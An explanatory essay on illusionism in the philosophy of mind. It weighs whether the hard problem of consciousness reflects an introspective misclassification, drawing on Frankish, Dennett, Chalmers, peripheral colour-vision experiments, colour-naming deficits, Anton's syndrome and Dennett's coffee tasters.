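# Illusionism about phenomenal consciousness and whether the hard problem is an introspective mistake

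## The argument that the hard problem is a labelling mistake

Illusionism is the view in the philosophy of mind that people really do see colours, taste food and feel pain, but that these experiences lack the special inner quality most people would, on reflection, say they have. Illusionists think experiences seem to have this quality because introspection, meaning whatever processes give a person beliefs about their own current mental states, systematically misrepresents them. Their opponents, phenomenal realists, hold that experiences really do have the quality, whether or not it is physical. If illusionists are right, the hard problem of consciousness arises because people have classified one kind of state as another.

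### Experience, qualia and functional states

Running a finger over sandpaper, smelling a skunk and feeling a sharp pain all feel very different. There is something it is like to have each of these experiences, and philosophers call this felt side of the mind phenomenal consciousness. The felt qualities themselves are called phenomenal properties, or qualia (singular "quale"). It is hard to deny that qualia exist in this broad sense, which comes, like the examples, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*.

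The trouble starts with a richer idea of qualia, which the American philosopher Daniel Dennett describes in *Quining Qualia* (1988). His examples are the particular way a glass of milk looks to someone at sunset and the particular way it tastes to them. On Dennett's summary, qualia are traditionally thought to have four features. They are ineffable, because no description can convey the exact taste to someone else. They are intrinsic, because the taste seems simple in its own right and would be the same whatever the drinker went on to think or do. They are private, because it seems that no test of behaviour or brain could settle how something tastes to another person. Dennett, for example, finds cauliflower faintly nauseating and wonders whether it tastes different to someone who eats it eagerly. Finally, they are directly apprehensible, because the drinker knows how the milk tastes without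 using an instrument or making an inference.

A functional state, by contrast, is defined by what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Being awake is an example, because a creature is awake if it takes in information from its surroundings and can use it to direct its behaviour, and there is nothing more to being awake. It is less obvious whether pain is only a functional state. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) separates two senses of the word. In the functional sense, pain is a hugely complex reaction to harmful stimuli, with effects all over the body, the mind and behaviour. In the phenomenal sense, it is an awfulness that the sufferer knows directly and that is distinct from all of those reactions.

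Dennett uses a thought experiment to test whether someone believes in qualia. A winery replaces its tasters with a machine that analyses a sample of wine and types out a chemical assay and a verdict, such as "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot, though lacking in stamina". The machine might well be more accurate and consistent than the human tasters, but many people feel sure that it still wouldn't taste the wine as they do, however fine its discriminations became. Dennett says that anyone who feels this believes in qualia in the sense he rejects.

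When someone judges that milk looks white to them, rather than that it is white, they make a higher-order judgement, which is about their own mental state and is produced by introspection. Most of the dispute over illusionism concerns how far higher-order judgements can go wrong. Zombies also feature heavily in the dispute. A zombie is an imagined being that is physically and functionally identical to a human but has no phenomenal consciousness. It would drink the milk and call it creamy without experiencing the taste. Many realists find such a being conceivable, and take this as a sign that feeling is something more than function.

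### The problem Chalmers set in 1995

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the hard problem its standard statement in his 1995 paper *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. He starts with what he calls the easy problems, such as explaining how a system discriminates between stimuli, integrates information, reports its own states, focuses its attention and controls its behaviour. "Easy" is relative, and Chalmers guesses that the details will take a century or two to work out. But each of these problems is about how a system performs some function, and once someone has specified a mechanism that performs it, little or nothing remains to explain.

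Chalmers argues that experience is different. Even if science had explained all the functions related to experience, one could still ask, "Why is the performance of these functions accompanied by experience?" He compares this with genes. A gene is by definition something that stores and transmits hereditary information, so someone who accepted that DNA does this, but complained that nobody had explained how it is a gene, would have misunderstood the word "gene". He thinks there is no such misunderstanding in accepting a full account of how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information, and then asking why any of this is felt.

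Chalmers applied the point to a neuroscientific theory of the time. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness, partly because neurons that oscillate in step might bind together information that the brain handles separately, such as an object's colour and its shape. Chalmers replied that if they are right about binding, the theory explains binding but does not help explain why bound information should be felt.

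The contrast between the gene and the experience is crucial here, and it rests on the judgement that experience, unlike a gene, has a nature beyond what it does. Illusionists dispute that judgement.

### Three responses to an anomaly

*Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016), the article that gave the view its present name, begins with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone. A scientist confronted with apparent cases would have three options. The first is to accept that the power is real and radically revise physics to include psychic forces. The second is to accept that it is real but explain it by known physical forces, such as electromagnetism. The third is to suspect a trick and work out how the performers make it look as if they are moving things with their minds.

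The same options exist for consciousness. Radical realists hold that phenomenal properties are real and cannot be explained without a deep change in theory. Frankish includes dualists in this group, along with those who appeal to new physics and those who think the solution is beyond human understanding. Conservative realists also hold that phenomenal properties are real, but expect to explain them with present cognitive science or modest extensions of it. Most physicalist theories are of this kind. Illusionists deny that phenomenal properties exist, so they can agree with the radicals that such properties would be deeply anomalous and with the conservatives that science needs no revolution.

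Illusionists deny that experiences have phenomenal properties, so they must explain why experiences seem to have them, and why the impression is so vivid. Frankish calls this the illusion problem. The introspective representations that produce the illusion cannot themselves have felt qualities, because the hard problem would then arise again for those representations.

The psychokinesis comparison is a fair enough way to set out the options, but realists will find it slanted, because few people have ever witnessed anything that looked like psychokinesis, whereas everyone has tasted something. Tom Clark makes a similar point in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, a written exchange with Frankish. Clark says that people describe felt qualities before they have any theory, that these qualities are what needs explaining, and that a hypothesis about the mind is poorly suited to eliminating them. Frankish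 replies that the belief in such qualities, rather than the qualities themselves, comes before theory, and that this belief can be false.

### Strong and weak illusionism

Weak illusionists hold that phenomenal properties exist but are not private, ineffable or intrinsic, although they seem to be. Strong illusionists hold that there are no phenomenal properties, and that introspection only represents experiences as having them. Frankish defends the strong view and uses the notion of a quasi-phenomenal property to distinguish it from the weak one. A quasi-phenomenal property is a non-phenomenal, physical property, possibly a messy compound one, that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property typically causes the introspective representation of felt redness when somebody looks at a ripe tomato. It isn't itself reddish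 or "feely". According to the strong illusionist, introspection responds only to properties like this. The weak illusionist has to say that experience also contains something really qualitative, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can say what that is without becoming committed to one of the other positions.

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey offers an analogy that Frankish borrows. A Penrose triangle can be drawn but cannot exist in three dimensions. Richard Gregory nevertheless built an ungainly object that looks like a solid Penrose triangle from the right angle. The object is real, and it really does look that way, but there is no Penrose triangle. Humphrey suggests that the brain similarly produces a state that looks magical when its owner introspects but is unremarkable from every other angle.

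### What illusionists do not deny

The most common objection to illusionism is that it denies something obvious. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that if there are no phenomenal properties, then there is no suffering, and nobody has ever caused anybody pain. Frankish calls this a highly uncharitable reading. Illusionists accept that people see, hear and feel pain, and that they notice these states and report them. Similarly, Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures, and biologists gave up the vital force without denying that organisms were alive. Pain is real on this account, and Frankish even says that if it weren't, illusionism would be false.

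Reports of experience still have value on this view. In *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to his critics, Frankish (2016) describes a man looking at a red postbox. The man may be right that he is seeing a red postbox, since redness is a way that surfaces reflect light, and wrong only if he adds that his experience has a reddish feel. Closer to Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary of the view that Frankish approved in September 2025, includes his comparison with a rainbow, which is real as an optical effect of light on water droplets but illusory as a coloured arc at some place in the sky.

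Frankish concedes that people are zombies in the technical sense, provided that phenomenal consciousness is the only thing a zombie lacks. But he rejects the idea that zombies have no inner life. In his view, having an inner life consists in being aware of one's own states through introspective mechanisms, and a functional duplicate of a human would have the same mechanisms.

Strawson rejects this sort of reply. He objects that anyone who says consciousness exists but means only the functions has reversed the word's meaning. The objection is reasonable, and appeals to epilepsy don't answer it, because a bystander can see a seizure but not the awfulness of pain, as realists understand it. Both sides think that people are in pain, but they disagree about whether the word "pain" picks out an extra quality and how anyone would know.

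### Where the view came from

The name "illusionism" dates from 2016, but the denial of phenomenal properties is older. In 1956 the psychologist and philosopher U. T. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, called such properties "mythological". He argued that someone who reports a green after-image is saying that they have the sort of experience they normally have when looking at a green patch of light, not describing a green item on an inner screen. J. J. C. Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, took up Place's thesis and appealed to Occam's razor against anything "irreducibly psychical". Frankish counts both men as deniers of phenomenal properties, though both kept sensations and identified them with brain processes, and Place blamed a bad theory of what reports describe, whereas later illusionists blame introspection itself. Dennett wrote in 1988 that there are no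 qualia, while granting that conscious experience is real, and in 1991 he compared consciousness to the icons on a computer screen, which help the user without resembling anything in the machine. In 1992 Georges Rey likened people who introspect to a child in a dark cinema who takes the cartoon creatures to be alive. Humphrey's impossible objects followed in 2011, as did Derk Pereboom's argument that introspection may misrepresent every experience, much as vision arguably misrepresents the colours of things. Pereboom's position is hard to label. Beghetto (2024), in *The Realist Dilemma*, classes him as a weak illusionist, whereas Frankish lists him among illusionism's defenders and remarks that his "phenomenal properties" may be merely quasi-phenomenal. Frankish preferred "illusionism" to the older "eliminativism" because "eliminativism" suggests that belief in phenomenal consciousness is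 only a theoretical error, whereas illusions are real and can be powerful. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish credits Jay Garfield with showing that the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu held similar ideas long before modern science.

### The misclassification argument

Frankish told Clark that talk of what experience is like does track something, but that "we misrepresent (or misclassify) that thing as phenomenal". The Substack writer jacktlab, in *Qualia realists*, reaches the same thought by way of cases in which people seem to be wrong about their own experience. If errors of that kind happen at all, the writer asks, why should the belief in qualia not be another of them? Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

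1. Introspection can be wrong about experience.
2. The belief that experience is not a functional state rests on introspection.
3. An account on which experience is a functional state is simpler than one that adds further, non-functional qualities.
4. So the belief that experience is not a functional state is probably a misclassification.

Ordinary illusions are not enough to support premise 1. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal, and a viewer who is fooled is wrong about the lines but right about how they look. jacktlab calls an experience radically deceptive when it inclines a person to believe something false about the experience itself. *Consciousness is not what it seems* (Frankish 2025) gives a possible everyday example. You scan the fridge for the pickles and see no jar, then look again and find it on the middle shelf. If the jar was present in your first experience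 of the shelf, you missed something in your own experience. If it wasn't, something else must have filled its place, and it is hard to say what. A realist may answer that only the belief about the experience is mistaken and that the experience itself is unaffected. That answer accepts premise 1 as it stands, but it may be enough to block the conclusion. More serious tests of the premise are people who are wrong about the colours they see, Dennett's two coffee tasters, who cannot tell what has changed, and, hardest of all, the supposed case of a pain that only seems to hurt.

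Many realists will want to reject premise 2. Chalmers, for example, believes that people have acquaintance with their experience, a direct awareness that involves no representation and cannot be mistaken. If people are acquainted with their qualia, their belief in qualia may rest on something better than fallible introspection. Frankish replies that acquaintance could not make that belief certain, because a person has to represent a quality to think about it, remember it or mention it to a friend, and any representation can be false. Realists can also say that they believe experience is non-functional because of an argument, such as the one about genes, rather than introspection. But that argument may have no force without an introspective judgement behind it. Zombies also bear on premise 2, since a zombie would say it is conscious, just as everyone else does, and would by hypothesis be wrong.

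Frankish bases premise 3 on a general rule that if a property resists physical explanation and shows up from only one point of view, the simplest hypothesis is that it is illusory. Clark thinks this is impatient. He reads Frankish as arguing that physicalism is likely true and cannot account for felt qualities, so there are none. But Clark replies that physicalism may seem unable to account for them only because the science is young. Frankish himself acknowledges that a theory is not simpler for leaving out something it then fails to explain, and that illusionists must still explain why experience seems as it does. The strength of premise 3 therefore depends on the mechanisms they propose. These include a brain that describes its own attention in simplified terms and a perceiver that treats its inputs as certain. Two further theories try to explain why the illusion is so hard to doubt.

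Together, the three premises support the conclusion only with some degree of probability, and how high a degree is open to argument. Frankish writes that if there is even a remote possibility of error about phenomenal consciousness, there is a strong case for inferring that the error is actual. This seems too quick, since a surveyor who sometimes misjudges the height of a tower is not thereby likely to be wrong that the tower exists. The illusionist's better reply is that the disputed belief concerns what sort of thing experience is, so it is more like the surveyor's belief that the tower is stone when it might be painted wood. Surveyors do make that kind of mistake, and looking harder from the same spot won't correct it. As Pereboom remarks about introspection, people can check their eyesight by walking round an object or measuring it, but they have no second vantage point on their own experience.

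The conclusion is also weaker than strong illusionism. A weak illusionist can agree that people misclassify a functional state as something private, ineffable and intrinsic, and still hold that phenomenal properties exist and are functional. Denying that phenomenal properties exist requires the further claim that nothing without those features deserves the name. Realists who define experience only by examples, such as pains and tastes, without mentioning privacy or ineffability, in effect reject this further claim.

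## People who are wrong about the colours they see

In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, Dennett describes a test of peripheral vision. You stare into your own eyes in a mirror, so that you notice if you glance away. Without looking, you take a card from a shuffled pack and hold it at arm's length, facing you, just outside your field of view. You then wiggle it while slowly bringing it round to the front. You see it move before you can tell whether it is red or black, and you can't identify the card until it is almost straight ahead. Yet the room probably seemed coloured to the edges of your vision the whole time.

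jacktlab, who quotes the instructions, tried them and at first got a different result. The first card looked plainly black and turned out to be red, and the next looked red and turned out to be black. These were mistakes about the cards, of the same ordinary kind as the Müller-Lyer illusion. After a few more attempts, though, a card at the edge no longer looked red or black but something indeterminate. Whenever jacktlab stopped trying to identify a card, the whole visual field seemed fully coloured again. If the edge of the visual field has no definite colours but seems to have them, then the experience is radically deceptive, and the mistake is no longer just about a card.

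The edge may instead be fully coloured in experience, but in a way that the person cannot report. Or it may be fully coloured until the person concentrates on a card, and then the colour vanishes or blurs. jacktlab could not tell by introspection which description was right, and concludes that introspection is unreliable whichever is right. This seems too harsh if attention changes the experience, because both reports could then be true when jacktlab made them. But nobody could check this by looking, because looking for the colour would remove it.

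Another possibility is that people make only a small mistake about their experience. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* describes a proposal that vision away from the centre keeps a compressed summary of a scene and loses the fine detail. Someone might then experience one side of the room as colourful without experiencing the card as red or as black, much as a crowd can look large without seeming to contain any particular number of people. The person would be right that the room looked coloured, and wrong only in assuming that each object in it looked a definite colour.

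Making people guess wouldn't help. Suppose they guessed the card's colour correctly nine times out of ten at a point where they said they could see no colour. Someone who believes in colour experiences that people cannot report would take this as evidence of such experiences, but someone who doesn't would say that the brain had processed the colour unconsciously.

### How much colour the periphery carries

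The card test makes side vision look worse than it is. The marks on a playing card are only a centimetre or two across, and how well people see colour away from the centre of their gaze depends heavily on size. Tyler (2015), in *Peripheral Color Demo*, calls the idea that the periphery has little or no colour vision a "widespread misconception". Colour vision depends on cells called cones, which are packed most densely at the centre of the retina, but the central five degrees contain only about 50,000 of the eye's roughly five million cones. (One degree is about the width of a centimetre at arm's length.) Because the brain devotes less of its visual cortex to each degree of the periphery, Tyler drew arrays of coloured disks that get bigger towards the edge. If you stare at the middle of the array from close up, the colours stay vivid about 45 degrees out, whereas a row of small disks of equal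 size fades towards the edge.

This demonstration relies on readers to judge how vivid the disks look, which is the kind of judgement in dispute. But Tyler also cites measurements of colour vision that stay roughly constant across the visual field when the patches grow in proportion. *What is visible across the visual field?* adds that falling sensitivity towards the edge does not rule out that the periphery can represent colour as the centre does, though it doesn't show that it must.

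So the eye can pick up plenty of colour from the side, at least when people attend to it. *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision* (Cohen, Botch and Robertson, 2020) tested whether people are aware of that colour when they are simply looking around. In the study, 160 people wore virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes, and had no task except to explore 360-degree films of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal. The first four films, each 20 seconds long, were fully in colour. The fifth was in colour for seven seconds, and then over five seconds the colour drained from everything except a disc around the point where the person was looking. For the last eight seconds the disc followed their gaze, so they found colour wherever they looked. The experimenters then asked four questions, starting with whether anything had seemed strange and ending with whether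 anything had been different about the colours.

Each participant saw one of four sizes of disc. When the disc's radius was 10 degrees, which is less than 5% of the display, 30% of people noticed nothing. The figure rose to 50% at 17.5 degrees, 65% at 25 degrees and 83% at 32.5 degrees. The experimenters then replayed the scene and pointed out the grey surroundings. Everybody was astonished to have missed them. Because everybody could now see the grey, a shortage of cones cannot explain why they missed it the first time.

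Attention explains much of this failure to notice. In a second experiment, 20 people who already knew about the trick pressed a button when they noticed the colour going. On average they missed the change half the time when the coloured disc had a radius of about 37.5 degrees, close to the 45 degrees that the headset could show. Cohen and colleagues stress that a disc of this size is less than a third of what people see in everyday life, and infer that people can miss a loss of colour from most of their visual world even when they are looking for it. This is partly an extrapolation, because the headset showed little beyond 45 degrees. Also, in the first experiment, seven people in ten noticed the change when the disc was smallest, although nobody had told them to look for anything.

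The experimenters asked about the scene, and a person can be wrong about a scene without being wrong about their experience of it. Someone who noticed nothing may never have experienced much colour in the surroundings, and been wrong to think they did. Or their experience may have had colour and lost it, in which case they missed a huge change in their own experience. Or their brain may have filled in the missing colour, so that the surroundings went on looking coloured. Only in this last case would they be right about their experience and wrong only about the film. Cohen and colleagues mention filling-in as a possibility, but point out that it is difficult to tell someone who sees the green of a tree from someone who merely knows that the tree is green. The idea of a compressed summary helps less here than it did with the card, because even a crude summary of a grey scene should differ from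 a summary of a colourful one.

Participants might also have noticed the grey and then forgotten it. Cohen and colleagues concede that it may be logically impossible to rule this out by questioning people afterwards. But they think it unlikely, because it would be surprising if people saw the colour disappear from over 95% of their view and immediately forgot it. Earlier computer experiments designed to separate forgetting from unawareness also favoured unawareness.

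*An embarrassment of richnesses*, a 2024 reply, raises a different objection, that people can experience a grey periphery without noticing it. The objection draws on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between having an experience and having access to it for thought and report. If someone's attention is too narrow for them to notice that the film has turned grey, it may also be too narrow for them to notice that their experience has. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that people see little colour. But it doesn't support the reliability of introspection, because it implies that people can fail to notice whether most of their visual experience is in colour. It is hard to see how further questions could settle the matter, since asking during the film draws attention to the colours and asking later relies on memory.

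Two of the researchers have since worked with others to test whether memory supplies the missing colour. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, had 12 people study five scenes in virtual reality. Later, before turning their heads towards part of a scene, six of them glimpsed the part next to it and the other six saw only grey. On the last trial, the view they turned to was grey except for a disc in the middle. Two of the six who had seen the glimpse noticed the missing colour and none of the other six did, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is also the opposite of what simple filling-in would predict, since a fresh memory of the colours should then have made people less likely to notice their absence. Zivsak and colleagues suggest that memory shapes what people expect to see, and that people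 become aware of the colour when those expectations fail.

Change blindness has prompted similar arguments. People often miss a large change to a picture, such as an object disappearing, if a flicker hides the moment it happens. Blackmore and colleagues concluded in 1995, in a passage quoted critically in *The Grand Grand Illusion Illusion*, that the richness of the visual world is to that extent an illusion. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, argues instead that peripheral vision preserves a lot of useful information but loses what people need for many of the tasks psychologists set, and that some of those tasks are inherently hard. Someone who misses a change may also have seen both pictures well but failed to compare them, which is a weakness in comparing experiences over time rather than in knowing the present one.

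### Patients who misname colours

jacktlab imagines a clearer case of someone who is wrong about colour experience. A patient has no working cones and ought to see only light and dark, but insists on seeing in full colour. The patient says correctly that grass is green and bananas are yellow, but does no better than chance with unfamiliar objects, and may give a different answer when shown the same object again. Perhaps this person sees in shades of grey and wrongly believes that they see colours. Perhaps they see real colours that change at random. Or perhaps they experience some other quality, such as a kind of texture, and think it is what everyone else means by colour. jacktlab argues that the patient could not tell by introspection which of these was true.

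In 1966 Geschwind and Fusillo described a real patient with almost the opposite problem, whom they had studied over several months. He could still write but could no longer read. He sorted colours without error, matched them to one another and to pictures of objects, and could say what colour a named object usually is. But he could not name a colour in front of him, or pick out a colour when he heard its name. He was quite unaware of this, and when asked to name a colour, he never simply said that he didn't know. Dennett used the case in *Quining Qualia*, and jacktlab challenges realists to give a coherent account of the man's qualia that doesn't make his experience radically deceptive.

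The explanation that vision and language had become disconnected meets this challenge fairly well. On this explanation, the man's colour vision and his knowledge of colour words were both sound, but information could not pass between them. He would have seen a red patch as anyone else does, while the speaking part of his brain produced a colour word without input from his eyes. Hearing himself say "blue" may not have brought the look of blue to mind either, in which case he had no mismatch to notice. The anatomy also fits this explanation. *The anatomic basis of pure alexia* (1983) describes 16 patients who had lost the ability to read, six of whom had also lost the names of colours. The damage responsible for the reading loss was in the white matter of the left occipital lobe, where it could interrupt visual pathways within and between the two halves of the brain.

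*Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming* (Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar patient in more detail: RDS, a 54-year-old man who had had a stroke on the left side of the brain. He named black, white and grey patches correctly 83% of the time, but coloured patches only 34% of the time, against 93% for comparable healthy people. In a test that required no words, he saw two discs, each containing two colours, and had to choose the disc whose colours belonged to the same category, such as two shades of blue. He was right 80% of the time, against 90% for healthy people of his age. When he had to pick the disc containing a colour that he heard named, he scored 76% and they scored 99%. Brain scans showed that only the right side of his brain still responded specifically to colour, and that the regions there were less strongly connected than usual to areas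 on the left involved in naming. RDS reported no change in how colours looked to him after the stroke.

The results for RDS make it likely that a person can have ordinary colour experience and be unable to name the colours. They also count against the idea that the man in 1966 had no colour experience, since it would be odd for someone who saw only grey to sort colours perfectly. A fleeting effect of attention is also unlikely, at least for RDS, who could look at each patch for as long as he liked. But RDS knew that he had trouble finding colour names. He hesitated, and often worked out the answer by reasoning, for example, that a patch was the colour of blood and so "must be red". A disconnection between vision and language therefore does not automatically make people unaware of it, and something else must explain why the man in 1966 never noticed.

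Whether he was wrong about his own experience depends on what counts as his judgement. If his sorting counts, he knew that one red patch looked like another, but if his words count, he sincerely judged that something looked blue when it looked red. More detailed brain scans would not settle this, because people could agree about every connection in his brain and still disagree about which counts.

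### Blind people who say they can see

In Anton's syndrome, people who have gone blind, usually through damage to the visual cortex, insist that they can see. Goldenberg and colleagues (1995) published conversations between a doctor and one such patient, H.S., whom Macpherson (2010) discusses in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*. H.S. correctly said that the doctor was wearing a white coat, but she seems to have said so because doctors usually do. When he covered his face with a black fan, she said she could still see his eyes and that his face was fairly tanned. When he snipped a pair of scissors, she asked whether they were scissors and admitted to guessing a little. After he silently hid them under the table, she described the handles above and the blades below, and said she was seeing them.

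*Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who could give his name, the hospital and the month, but didn't blink when something moved suddenly towards his eyes. He said he could see. He reported a white coat when shown a pair of scissors, and insisted he was right after misidentifying a watch. Ferreira and colleagues could not rule out delirium, and his sight partly returned over the following months, so he may not be a pure case of Anton syndrome.

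Misnaming colours can seem to be a fault only of speech, but Anton's syndrome often affects behaviour too. The man in 1966 behaved correctly as long as he didn't have to use colour words, whereas Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, describe an 83-year-old woman who denied being blind and walked into objects. Disconnection may still be part of the explanation. According to *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes*, nobody knows why these patients deny their blindness, but the cause is probably more often damage to white matter in the parietal lobe, which cuts off communication between regions, than damage to the cortex itself. The parts of the brain that form beliefs might then get no signal that vision has failed. This would explain why patients go on believing that they can see, but it would leave open whether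 they have any visual experience at the time.

Macpherson sets out two answers to that question. The more common one is that H.S. has some strange visual experience, perhaps similar to imagining something, and that faulty reasoning stops her rejecting the belief that she sees. Macpherson prefers the other, that H.S. has no visual experience at all. On this account, H.S. falsely judges both that she is seeing things and that she is having visual experiences. It also holds that she unknowingly makes up the details from what she already believes, what she hears and what people suggest to her.

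One of Macpherson's reasons comes from Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which blind people have vivid visual hallucinations. In a study she cites, 82% of patients always knew at once that what they saw was unreal. So a blind person can have visual experiences without coming to believe that they can see. But defenders of the common answer never said that strange experience was enough on its own to produce that belief. They can reply that people with Anton's syndrome also fail to reason normally, unlike people with Charles Bonnet syndrome.

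The pattern of H.S.'s reports is better evidence. She claimed to see the doctor's eyes but wasn't sure whether he was wearing glasses. If her experiences had changed with the conversation, scissors would have appeared at the sound of a snip, and a face would have gained features as the doctor asked about them. Macpherson thinks a normal person would find this disturbing and mention it, whereas patients with Anton's syndrome do not. The argument is persuasive, but Macpherson acknowledges that it isn't conclusive. Dreams change in much the same way without alarming the dreamer, and H.S. may not have been in a state to be surprised. She also insisted that her sensations were visual and not just mental images, though she accepted that they were unlike normal sight.

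Research into why patients are unaware of their blindness has not decided between the two answers. In *When visual metacognition fails* (2024), as summarised by Ferreira and colleagues, Michel, Gao and colleagues propose that people notice a loss of vision by detecting a gap between what they expect to see and what they do see, and then revising their belief about their own sight. Michel and colleagues add that people often fail to notice visual deficits, and very commonly do so when they have lost half of their visual field. Neuroscience News reported in 2023 that Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues had linked unawareness of blindness to brain regions involved in vision and in monitoring one's own mind, and unawareness of deficits more generally to regions involved in memory. These findings help to explain why patients go on believing that they can see. Scans might one day show whether visual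 areas become active whenever a patient like H.S. claims to see something. Such activity would favour the view that she has some visual experience, but only for someone who already accepts that it is enough for experience, and theories of consciousness disagree about that.

### Detail, naming and the loss of a whole sense

Realists who commented on jacktlab's post were mostly untroubled by these cases. One reader replied that someone who mistakes a grey quale for a red one still has a quale, so an error about what an experience is like cannot show that there are no qualia. The same reader noted that jacktlab ended up describing the look of the card as indeterminate, which sounds like an accurate introspective description of peripheral vision. On this view, jacktlab had a false theory about how detailed peripheral vision is, and introspection corrected it. jacktlab answers that the mistakes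 presuppose only experience, not the private, ineffable and intrinsic qualities that illusionists reject, and that a robot could misrepresent the colour of a card too. Both seem right that the cases don't settle whether there are qualia, since they neither rule them out nor presuppose them.

Another reader, who is not a realist, explained that realists have usually distinguished having an experience from classifying it. To say that something looks red is to draw a conclusion about how one's present experience resembles others, and such conclusions can be false. This fits the misnamed colours and also a story that jacktlab quotes from the philosopher Pete Mandik, who once watched a German film on LSD and felt intensely that he understood the dialogue, although he speaks no German and never thought to ask what anyone was saying. jacktlab says that Mandik was wrong about his own experience.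 But a feeling of understanding can surely occur without understanding, just as déjà vu can occur in a place one has never visited, so Mandik may have been right about how it felt even though he was wrong about understanding German.

A realist can concede all this and still say that people cannot be wrong about having some visual experience, even if they are wrong about which colour they are experiencing. A third reader tried to undermine this with an imaginary patient called Jones. A scientist gives Jones the hearing of a bat but takes away his sight. Jones wakes up, walks easily round the room by echo, and says that nothing has changed. He cannot tell the colours of unfamiliar objects, and he stumbles about when he puts on headphones, but he swears that he can still see. The reader concluded that Jones has mistaken hearing for vision. Another reader suggested that Jones might really have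 visual experiences, which his brain now constructs from sound. That is reasonable, since Jones has detailed and accurate information about the shape of the room, and his brain might well present it visually.

It is harder to give this answer for H.S., because her brain had hardly any information to turn into an experience. If Macpherson is right about her, a person can be wrong about whether they are having any visual experience at all. The evidence makes this a serious possibility but does not establish it. Even then, H.S. could hear the doctor and feel the chair beneath her, so she was right to think that she was having experiences of some kind. Macpherson says that a purer case is easy to imagine, in which doctors temporarily deaden a patient's other senses as well and the patient still claims to be having experiences, but this is a thought experiment. It is also a further step to say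 that people can be wrong about what sort of thing experience is, and not just about whether they are having one.

Macpherson accepts that people may go wrong as H.S. seems to, but she is still certain that she has experiences. She borrows an idea from philosophers who hold that seeing a dagger and hallucinating one are quite different states, even if the person cannot tell which they are in. She thinks that introspecting a real experience likewise differs from merely judging that one has an experience, so a blind person's mistake does not undermine a sighted person's knowledge. An illusionist will reply that H.S. also insisted that her sensations were visual, and could not discover by introspection that she was wrong.

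## Two coffee tasters who cannot tell what has changed

In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett imagines two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have worked at Maxwell House for about six years. Their job is to make sure that the coffee's flavour never changes. They appear healthy, unlike the patients with brain disorders who misname colours or deny their blindness. Both loved the coffee when they arrived, but neither likes it now.

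Chase says that the coffee tastes as it always did, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed and he would still love the old taste, but that Maxwell House no longer tastes that way to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds, or with whatever analyses their signals. The other tasters assure him that the coffee hasn't changed, and he notices no difference from one day to the next.

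### What would make each man right

Chase is right if a sip produces the same sensory state in him as it did six years ago and only his reaction has changed. Sanborn is right if his sensory state has changed and his reactions have not. But either man could be in the other's position without knowing it. The taste may have changed too slowly for Chase to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standards may have risen while his memory exaggerates how good the coffee used to taste. Dennett compares this with returning to a childhood classroom and finding the desks surprisingly small. As a child grows, so does their idea of what counts as large, but their memory of the desk doesn't adjust. Each man may also have changed a little in both ways.

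Chase can't tell these possibilities apart by introspection, because he would have to compare today's sip with one from six years ago, which he can only remember. If the two seem to match, the taste may have stayed the same, or the taste and his memory of it may have changed together. Dennett makes the same point with a surgical prank. Someone wakes up to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow. A surgeon could have crossed signals in the optic nerve, changing how things look, or could instead have tampered with the links to memory, so that the victim misremembers how grass used to look. The victim would be equally startled either way, and could not tell from the experience which operation had taken place.

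### Where outside tests run out

Other people could judge what has changed better than Chase can, at least up to a point. If he can't recognise a coffee that he sipped a few minutes earlier, we have little reason to trust his memory of a taste from six years ago. If he does very well in blind tastings and knows a lot about styles of coffee, his claim to sophistication becomes more credible. Physiologists could also look for a fault close to Sanborn's taste buds, and they have had some success with similar questions about vision. In 1984 von der Heydt and colleagues found that neurons fairly early in the visual pathway respond to illusory edges, which people see where a drawing has none, much as they do to real ones. Many researchers had thought that these edges came from high-level interpretation.

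Such tests work best in extreme cases. Everything Chase says or does about coffee depends on both how it tastes to him and how he reacts to that taste. Suppose, crudely, that his enjoyment equals the quality of the taste minus the height of his standards. If his enjoyment has fallen by three points, his standards may have risen by three, or the taste may have got worse by one while his standards rose by two. We cannot tell which from his enjoyment alone, and further tests may be too coarse to detect a small difference.

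Even complete knowledge of Chase's brain might not show what has changed. Dennett imagines that a surgeon crosses the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty to him and salt tastes sour. Chase gradually adapts until he passes every test as he did before the operation. Physiologists then discover that his brain has adapted by changing how it compares present tastes with remembered ones. If the experience of taste occurs before this comparison, sugar still tastes salty to Chase, but he no longer remembers it tasting different. If the experience occurs after the comparison, sugar tastes sweet to him again. The physiology is the same on both accounts, so it can't settle which is right. Chase's opinion can't settle it either, because that is what the physiologists set out to check.

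Dennett concludes that people's convictions about such changes are generally worse evidence than what outsiders can gather. Similarly, a thermometer reading is better evidence of a fever than feeling feverish.

### The case against the four features

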